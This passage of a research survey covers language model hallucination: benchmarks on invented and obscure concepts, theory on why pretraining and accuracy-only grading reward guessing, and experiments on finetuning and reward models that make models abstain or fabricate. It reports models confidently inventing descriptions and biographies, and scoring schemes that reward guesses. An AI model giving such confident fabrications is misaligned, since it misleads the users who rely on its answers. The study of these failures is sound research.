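Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more about more plausible names. A name's hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.19 with the probability a language model gave the name and 0.21 with the name's similarity to the real concept behind it. Both correlations are weak, but they matter for out-of-distribution hallucination because the names in PhantomBench that looked least like ordinary text led to slightly fewer false descriptions. A completely strange input, such as a string of random letters, might lead to fewer still, but PhantomBench includes none.

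A concept missing from Dolma may still exist, partly because the corpus has nothing from after 2023. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for the 2,260 concepts in the two subsets, and it classified 104 as existing. A separate check found that 156 had a close variant in Dolma. Removing either group changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so mistaken entries can't account for the results.

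Models sometimes silently replaced the invented concept with a real one. For example, a model might answer a question about "deathinducing excitation" by describing the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. The description may be accurate, but a user could easily miss that it is about something else.

Web search makes more difference than any of these details. The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search before they answer, and Jung and Gonen noticed that this often led them to abstain on invented concepts, probably because a search with no results gives the model a sign of nonexistence that it lacks on its own. Jung and Gonen did not measure the effect, and the rates above come from models answering without search.

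They expect search to help less with rare concepts, because it returns only a few pages and the model may then fill in the rest. In languages with less material online, a missing result is weaker evidence that a thing doesn't exist, so models might wrongly decline to answer questions about real things. Some organisations also can't let a model search because of privacy, security or cost. Hospitals and national security agencies are among the most likely to face such restrictions, and errors there are especially harmful.

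### Why NameRank seems to show the opposite

NameRank, a test of which people and things language models know, appears to give a much more favourable result. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models on 4,685 real names and 45 invented ones, which included researchers, founders, medallists and papers. A name's score is the share of models that recognise it. The 41 invented people and artefacts averaged 0.01. The four invented papers scored higher, at 0.06, probably because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper is about.

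Li and Shi's judge counts a name as recognised only if the answer contains a specific, true fact that the model could not have guessed or taken from the question. No such facts exist for an invented person, so a model would score zero whether it made up a full biography for every invented name or answered "unknown" each time. The score therefore does not measure how often the models declined to describe the invented people. On PhantomBench, making up every biography would give a hallucination rate of 100%, and always answering "unknown" would give a rate of 0%.

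Li and Shi also describe a group of models in their panel that never refuse and always produce a confident-looking biography. Among the answers that were not refusals, their judge found that 84,518 showed real recognition of the subject and 43,831, about a third, showed no specific knowledge of it. Some of those 43,831 probably just restated the question or kept to generalities, so this is not a count of fabrications.

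This happened even though the question told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. The question asked what the model knew about a named person "who" had a given role. That wording presupposes that the person exists, as most of PhantomBench's questions do, but PhantomBench's questions do not include an option to abstain. Including one probably makes abstention more likely, though neither study compared the same question with and without it.

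A second experiment by Li and Shi gives better evidence that leading models can tell invented names from real ones. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or knew neither. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the model knew, the models preferred the invented name, or declared a tie, only once. When both names were invented, they answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.

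This is compatible with PhantomBench's results. PhantomBench's paired question asks a model directly about its own knowledge, which is similar to asking whether a concept exists, and Gemini 3.6 Flash also did well on that question. Its hallucination rate rose when the question asked for content instead. Li and Shi's experiment didn't ask for details comparable to an invented person's date of birth, so it can't show whether the same three models would have supplied them.

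The studies also differ in the models they test and the kinds of names they invent. Li and Shi's panel includes several of the strongest models available in mid-2026, while PhantomBench relies mainly on small open ones. A person's name gives a model fewer clues for a description than "levamisole dermatitis", whose parts suggest a meaning. The scoring rule is enough to explain the near-zero scores, but measuring the other influences separately would require testing the same models on the same invented names with both styles of question.

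### How often the newest models guess

The most recent figures for models released in the autumn of 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test of real facts that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched in November 2025. It measures both how much factual knowledge models have and whether they decline to answer when they lack it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. On the original test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

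That version had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The current version has 3,000, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies, and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + unattempted answers)

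so it leaves out every question the model gets right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026 at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the same model second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the 2025 version, and the change of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two Gemini models.

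A model can have a high hallucination rate while giving few false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which implies that the model answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate would then be around 57%, because those 12 points are part of the 21% of questions it fails to get right. A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines to answer the others, as LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, does with a rate of 8%.

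These percentages therefore aren't directly comparable with PhantomBench's. Models should abstain on every PhantomBench question about meaning, date or place, and they all get the same questions. AA-Omniscience counts against a model only the questions it failed. Those differ between models, and the ones failed by models that know more tend to be harder.

AA-Omniscience also differs in subject matter, since it consists of ordinary questions about things that exist. A model may not have seen the facts it lacks, or may have seen them only rarely, but the questions need not be out-of-distribution. A rate of 59% shows that GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it lacks a fact, but not how it would respond to a question about the Delta Air train crash. The similarity between rare and invented concepts in PhantomBench suggests that a model that often guesses about obscure facts will also describe invented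 things, but Jung and Gonen found that similarity in older and mostly much smaller models.

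## How errors arise on inputs that resemble the training data

AA-Omniscience consists of ordinary questions about real things, and the leading models still get many of them wrong. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang released a mathematical theory of such errors in September 2025. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even when every training text is true and users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts.

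The proof relies on the fact that a model that reliably generates true statements can also be used to recognise them. So if nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, a model fitted to that data will generate false ones.

### Generating text and judging it

Let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements about people's birthdays. It consists of the valid texts, *V*, and the errors, *E*. The training distribution is *p*, which by assumption contains no errors, and the model's own distribution is *p̂*. The model's error rate is

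err = *p̂*(*E*)

which is the probability that the model generates an error.

Kalai and colleagues then define a separate task, Is-It-Valid. Each text has a 50% chance of coming from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and a 50% chance of coming from *E*, with every error equally likely. A classifier sees only the text and must decide whether it is valid. In the paper's examples, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" are valid, while "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error.

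Any language model can serve as such a classifier. It computes *p̂*(*x*) for the text *x*, and the text passes as valid if this probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. This threshold is the probability each error would get if a model spread its entire output evenly over the errors. Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of texts that this classifier gets wrong, |*V*| the number of valid texts, and *T* the set of texts that pass. Then

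err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|

The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model gives to the texts that pass and their probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the classifier wrongly accepts. The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|*E*|, whereas the coin-toss task presents it with a probability of 1/(2|*E*|). Each one therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

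Rejected valid texts also count double. Suppose they make up 30% of the training distribution. They then add 15 percentage points to errᵢᵢᵥ. If δ is zero, the model also assigns 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Hardly any of that can go to valid texts, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, for a total of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Almost all of the 30%, which is twice the 15 points added to errᵢᵢᵥ, must therefore go to errors.

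The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about 1,000 people. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects every statement and is wrong half the time. Because no statement passes, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

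The correction |*V*|/|*E*| is small here because there are many wrong dates for each person. For a single true-or-false question it equals 1 and cancels the bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. They also extend the main theorem to prompts. In that version, the classifier judges prompt-response pairs, and the correction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so its correction is 2/364.

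The same bound would apply to a model that produced whole documents at once instead of one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

The theorem guarantees errors only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration, and compare it to checking a weather forecaster. On days when the forecast chance of rain is above some level, the average forecast should match the share of those days on which it rains. Full calibration requires a match at every level, while δ measures the mismatch only at the level 1/|*E*|.

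Pretraining tends to shrink this gap because the gap makes the loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose the model gives the set *T* a total probability of 70%, but texts in *T* make up only 60% of the training distribution. Multiply the model's probability for every text in *T* by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. At *s* = 1, the average loss *L* changes with *s* at the rate

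d*L*/d*s* = *p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*) = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

Lowering *s* slightly therefore lowers the loss. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the gap must be close to zero.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. These results support the account but don't prove it, because confidence in the options A to D is not the same quantity as δ.

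A model can have a small δ without knowing much. For example, a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Under the theorem, a model can still avoid all errors if it gives up calibration. If a model always outputs "I don't know", and that response makes up 5% of the training distribution, δ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore applies mainly to pretrained models. Finetuning can move a model away from the distribution of its training text, which is often what developers want.

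### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Kalai and Vempala distinguish facts that follow rules from facts they call arbitrary. A model can work out that 572 < 120523 once it has learned how numbers compare, but it can't infer from other text that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary facts.

The 2025 paper turns this into a simplified model of the training data. Each prompt *c*, such as a question about one person's birthday, occurs with probability μ(*c*). Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from the possible answers and independently of other prompts. A training example gives either that answer or "I don't know". A prompt is a singleton if it appears with its answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*.

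Counting facts that appear once helps predict errors about facts that never appear, because the count can be used to estimate how often new facts will come up. Suppose a source has produced ten statements about birthdays, of which six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and two come from the obituaries of two other people. The singleton rate is 2/10, so deleting one statement at random has a 20% chance of removing the only mention of someone's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next statement from this source has roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

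For a person missing from the training data, the model can't do better than chance. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the person's birthday as drawn at random after training, which is possible because training never used that date. Suppose the classifier accepts *k* of the 365 dates for this person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − *k*/365, and on average it accepts a share *k*/365 of the wrong dates. The Is-It-Valid task weights each kind of mistake by one half, so the classifier is wrong half the time whatever *k* is. The factor of 2 in the main theorem then cancels this half, leaving the full share of missing birthdays.

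The result is the arbitrary-facts bound. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*꜀| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*꜀| is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*, and min|*E*꜀| is its smallest value over all prompts. The term with √*N* accounts for chance variation in which examples the training data include. With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the bound is as follows.

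| Training examples | Singleton rate | Correction for valid answers | Correction for sampling | Bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the corrections exceed 20% and the result guarantees no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues often give a shorter version, in which a 20% singleton rate means that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary is fair only for a large data set and a well-calibrated model. The errors concern people the model never saw, though the shorter version could suggest that they concern the singletons themselves. A model that had memorised every birthday it saw would still make these errors.

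The bound can't be much higher, because a calibrated method that Kalai and colleagues describe nearly reaches it. The method memorises every date in the data. For people whose dates aren't in the data, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts. The corpus had only about 5,000 examples, far too few for the arbitrary-facts bound to guarantee anything, so the experiment suggests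 that the relationship also holds in cases the proof does not cover. It is weaker evidence about large commercial models, whose training data are much messier.

Singletons don't explain every invented fact. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other works' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles exactly, and the *Nature* paper notes that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. If so, these errors come from the model rather than from gaps in the data.

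More data doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. A bigger crawl of the web would add second mentions of some people, but it would also add new people who are mentioned only once.

### Weak models, hard problems and false data

A model can also fail on a perfectly regular pattern if it can't represent that pattern well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from only the two words before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". The two words before "her" or "his" are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must make the same prediction for both.

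Their multiple-choice theorem gives the cost. If every prompt has one right answer among at least *C* choices, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of this design can reach on the Is-It-Valid task. For the trigram model, *C* is 2 and opt is 1/2, so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. A billion more sentences of the same sort would not change that.

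Modern models have a milder version of this problem with spelling. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, although there is only one. It processes the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it does not receive the letters directly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and infer that the weakness lay in DeepSeek-V3 itself. The comparison supports this, though the two models' later training also differed.

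Other questions are hard for any model because the answer takes too much computation. For example, a prompt may ask the model to decrypt a message. If the encryption is secure, no feasible method can tell the right decryption from a wrong one much better than chance, so errᵢᵢᵥ is close to 1/2. A calibrated model will then get nearly all such decryptions wrong, except when it abstains. These errors can occur on ordinary prompts, even though an exact rule links the prompt to the answer.

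Finally, the training text may contain false statements, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their bounds. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training data is matching the training distribution well. Finetuning reduces some of these errors, including the repetition of conspiracy theories.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define a formal world by a function *f* that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it receives, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input.

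The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, can be listed as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The correct answers *f* are then defined so that *f*(*s*₀) differs from *h*₀'s answer to *s*₀, *f*(*s*₁) differs from *h*₁'s answer to *s*₁, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. If *f*(*s*ᵢ) is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to *h*ᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

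Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their 2025 paper describes a simple program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes arithmetic to a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. In a talk on the same work, Vempala adds that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

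Both sides can be right because they count abstention differently. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" is an error unless *f* gives that answer. They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that any model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

The words "some formal world" greatly weaken the conclusion. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' program answers sums that are not on any list, and the proof can supply a world in which one of those answers is wrong, but in that world 3 + 8 would not be 11. The proof defines what is true so that the models are wrong, whereas users ask about a world that is already fixed. It also doesn't establish how often a model would be wrong on the questions people actually ask.

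Xu and colleagues make a stronger case with particular problems. Listing every 50-character string made from two symbols requires writing more than 10¹⁵ strings. For some problems in logic, no program can always give the right yes-or-no answer. These limits don't depend on an artificial choice of *f*, and a model that always answers will sometimes be wrong, though it can decline to answer instead. Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives outside information, such as from a database or a search engine. The two papers therefore agree, more than their titles suggest, that a useful model can't answer everything correctly and avoids falsehoods by leaving some questions unanswered.

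### Why tests reward guessing

Finetuned models could abstain more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns its answer a probability *q* of being correct, its expected score is *q* for answering and zero for abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with *q* = 1/365, has a slightly higher expected score than abstaining.

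"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." The exception, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a helpful answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

The *Nature* paper shows how scoring by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. So o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

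Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The expected score for answering is then

*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 3

which is positive only when *q* is above 0.75. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The random birthday guess now costs almost 3 points. The *Nature* paper mostly uses an equivalent version in which abstaining earns 75% of the credit and errors earn nothing.

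Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the grading rules would change which methods look worthwhile. They gave four models a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading with no stated rules, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

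GPT-5-mini also guessed more when told that errors carried no penalty. It declined only 1.5% of the time and scored 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. In the ordinary test, it had evidently declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

However, the models didn't adjust enough to high penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the double-checking method, all four of the larger models had negative scores, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty doesn't help much when a model overestimates how often it is right.

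The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is sound, and the experiments show that scoring rules can change which model or method ranks highest. They do not measure how much past leaderboards contributed to today's hallucinations, because none of them involved training a model under different scoring rules. Other researchers have tested how changing the rewards used in training affects abstention.

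The incentive to guess is also weaker for invented things than for obscure ones. A festival that never took place has no correct date, so guessing one earns no credit even under ordinary grading. A model could still learn to guess on questions that have answers and then do the same on questions that don't, particularly if it can't tell the two apart.

### Where the theory stops

The bounds describe a model's average error on prompts that follow the training distribution. These include questions about unseen birthdays, but not questions about entermolecule chemistry. If questions about invented terms made up one prompt in a billion, a model's behaviour on all of them could change err by at most one billionth. The bound is the same whether the model always abstains on such questions or always makes up an answer.

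The main inequality would still hold for a different set of prompts, since it applies to any error-free distribution and any model. But δ would then measure calibration on the new prompts, while pretraining lowers the loss only on the old ones. δ could therefore be so large that the inequality no longer implies a minimum error rate. The arbitrary-facts bound also assumes that every prompt has a correct answer other than "I don't know", which may not be true of the new prompts.

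Kalai and colleagues recognise this gap in their 2025 paper. They list distribution shift, a difference between training prompts and later ones, as a further cause of error, but do not treat it formally. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" This is a well-known trick question that probably appears in plenty of training text, so an altered riddle would illustrate the point better. Kalai and Vempala offer a clearer case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true completion, and a calibrated model is unlikely to break off and say that it does not know, because few training texts do so in mid-sentence.

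The *Nature* paper omits the list of further causes and says that error rates may be even higher when prompts come from a different distribution. This is plausible, but the theorems don't imply it, and in PhantomBench models gave slightly fewer false descriptions for the least plausible names.

| Cause of error | Does it need an out-of-distribution input? | Would more data of the same kind help? |
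|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fact missing from the data | No | Partly: it fills some gaps, but new facts also appear only once |
| False statements in the data | No | No, if the new data contain the same falsehoods |
| Model unable to represent the pattern | No | No: the model has to change |
| Too much computing required | No | No: the problem stays as hard |
| Grading that rewards guesses | No | No: the scoring has to change |
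| Distribution shift | Yes | Little, because such data rarely include inputs of the new kind |

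## How a model falls back on a default guess when a question is unfamiliar

One proposal is that a model given an input unlike its training data falls back on a default guess. This is the answer, or spread of answers, that does best on average when the input gives the model no usable information. In a quiz where A, B, C and D are correct equally often, the default guess gives each letter a probability of 25%. Katie Kang and her collaborators reported this pattern in 2023, mostly in image-processing networks, and in 2024 in finetuned language models.

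### The best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the default guess the optimal constant solution. It is the single output *f* that makes the average training loss as small as possible:

*f*\* = arg min (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *y*ᵢ is the correct label for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so *f*\* is the best answer a network could give without seeing them. For a classifier, *f*\* is the share of each label in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, *f*\* is "70% cat, 30% dog" for every photograph. For a network that predicts people's ages and learns from squared error, *f*\* is the average age in the training data.

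Researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to a default guess that stays the same whatever the input. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models.

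The evidence from text is the weakest because it comes from one dataset, and the researchers included only misclassified reviews in the out-of-distribution test set to make the shift larger. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the default guess.

### Why the input's influence can shrink

A layer of a neural network computes something like σ(*W*φ + *b*), where φ is the output of the previous layer and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The weights *W* determine how strongly the layer responds to different patterns in φ. The biases *b* are the same for every input.

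Training adjusts a layer's weights *W* to respond to patterns that are common in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that an unusual input produces features φ that match those patterns less well, which makes *W*φ smaller, and that the signal then shrinks further from layer to layer. If *W*φ reached zero, the layer would output σ(*b*), its activation function applied to its bias, whatever the input was, and the network's final output would also be constant.

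They checked each step on networks that classified handwritten digits and small colour photographs. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, *W*φ shrank in the later layers, and less of φ lay in the directions *W* responds to most strongly. They also calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, and found that it was close to the optimal constant. This last check matters because a vanishing signal explains why the output is constant but doesn't explain why that constant is a good guess.

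Some of their networks predicted both a number and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose on unusual inputs, as it would if the outputs were moving towards the optimal constant. It would have fallen if all outputs had drifted towards zero. They also proved that features can shrink in this way in a simplified class of networks, though the proof doesn't cover large language models.

### When unusual inputs produce confident answers

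Before this work, the prevailing view was that networks behave erratically on unusual inputs and are often confidently wrong. For example, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf explained in 2019 why a common type of network gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data. However, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on unusual inputs.

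An unfamiliar input can make a model more confident or move it toward its default guess, depending on how the input is unusual. Suppose a classifier gives two labels scores of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If an input is ten times as large in a direction the weights respond to, the scores become 20 and 10, and the first label gets more than 99.99%. An input that is just as far away in a direction the weights ignore leaves both scores near their constant terms, which are the same for every input.

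The exceptions that Kang, Setlur and colleagues found fit this explanation. One was adversarial images, which they had altered to make a digit classifier fail. These images produced larger features than ordinary ones, and predictions further from the constant. The other was photographs of faces with impulse noise, which scatters specks over an image. A network that estimated age gave higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. It did revert to the constant when the faces were blurred.

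An invented name such as "levamisole dermatitis" has familiar parts that suggest an answer. It is probably more like the speckled face than the rotated digit, so it may still influence the model's answer. The 2023 results therefore don't imply that a language model will give the same answer to every invented name.

They do show that the constant answer can be a cautious one. In a final set of experiments, a system earned 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one and scored 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one earns on average

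0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

A network that predicted the reward of each action had a default guess that favoured abstaining, and it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

### The default guess in a finetuned language model

In their 2024 paper on unfamiliar finetuning examples, Kang and colleagues adapted this idea to language models, which already have a great deal of knowledge when finetuning begins. If a finetuning question is familiar, the model can build on an association between question and answer that it learned in pretraining. If the question is unfamiliar, no such association exists. The model can still lower its loss by learning what kinds of answers go with unfamiliar questions. They define the default guess, which they call an intelligent "blind guess",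 as

*P*ᵤₙ = arg min Σᵢ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples

where *P* is a distribution over answers and *s*ᵢ is the target answer, or the reward function, for example *i*. The 2023 constant depends on all the training data. This one depends only on the unfamiliar part of the finetuning data, so developers could change a model's response to unfamiliar questions by relabelling that part alone.

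In ordinary finetuning, the loss is −log *P*(*s*ᵢ), and the distribution that minimises it matches how often each answer occurs. If half the unfamiliar questions have the answer B and half have C, giving B and C 50% each leads to an average loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), while spreading the probability evenly over A to D leads to ln 4 (about 1.39).

To test this prediction, Kang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They scored each question's unfamiliarity as the negative log of the probability that the pretrained model gave to the correct letter, and treated scores above 0.36 as unfamiliar. This threshold is a probability of about 70%, so the model would usually get some "unfamiliar" questions right. One version of the finetuning data had correct letters spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the correct answer was B for half of the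 unfamiliar questions and C for the other half.

When new questions were familiar, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model finetuned on answers spread evenly across the letters approached 25% for each letter, and the other model's predictions approached 50% for B and 50% for C. This happened whichever letter was correct.

They then used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and treated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than six of 12 attempts wrong. They compared three ways of labelling the finetuning data:

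| Labels in the finetuning data | Response as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

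The third model is a control. Its finetuning data included "I don't know" as often as the second model's did, so exposure to the phrase alone can't explain why the second model abstained selectively. The phrase has to be paired with questions the model can't answer. More surprisingly, the first model learned to give false answers to unfamiliar questions even though all its finetuning answers were true, because producing an answer of the right kind was easier to learn than each fact.

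### Rewards that favour guessing or abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the default guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random choice among four options then earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

During training, one model received a reward of −3 for abstaining and another received 0. On average, guessing earned the first model more than abstaining did, but earned the second model less. As MMLU questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed at random, and the second increasingly abstained.

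When abstaining earns a reward of 0, answering is the better choice only if the answer is more than 60% likely to be correct. When abstaining earns −3, answering is better if it has any chance of being correct. In TriviaQA, which has no list of options, a guess with a 1% chance of being correct earns −2.95 on average. That is barely better than abstaining, but the model trained with the −3 reward for abstaining also guessed more as questions became less familiar.

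Before reinforcement learning began, the starting model for MMLU already chose the abstention option half the time, and the one for TriviaQA already answered "I don't know" 40% of the time. The rewards therefore affected when the models abstained, but the experiment doesn't show that a reward alone can teach a model to abstain if it never does so to begin with.

Reward models, which score answers during this kind of training, have default guesses too. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models' predictions for unfamiliar answers approached 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and 0 when all of them were wrong.

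A reward model that defaults to high scores will reward made-up details. To avoid this, researchers trained a "conservative" reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by Llama 2 7B, the same model it was built on. Llama 2 tended to write false statements where it lacked knowledge, so the training examples on unfamiliar subjects mostly had low scores. The standard reward model was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which could contain true details that Llama 2 could not recognise as true.

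Llama 2 7B was then trained in three ways to write biographies and plot summaries. The figures below show the share of its factual statements that were true after each type of training.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on Wikipedia's opening sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

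The last model achieved this mainly by writing fewer false statements. It wrote at least as many true ones as the model trained with finetuning alone.

### How a default guess can contain specific details

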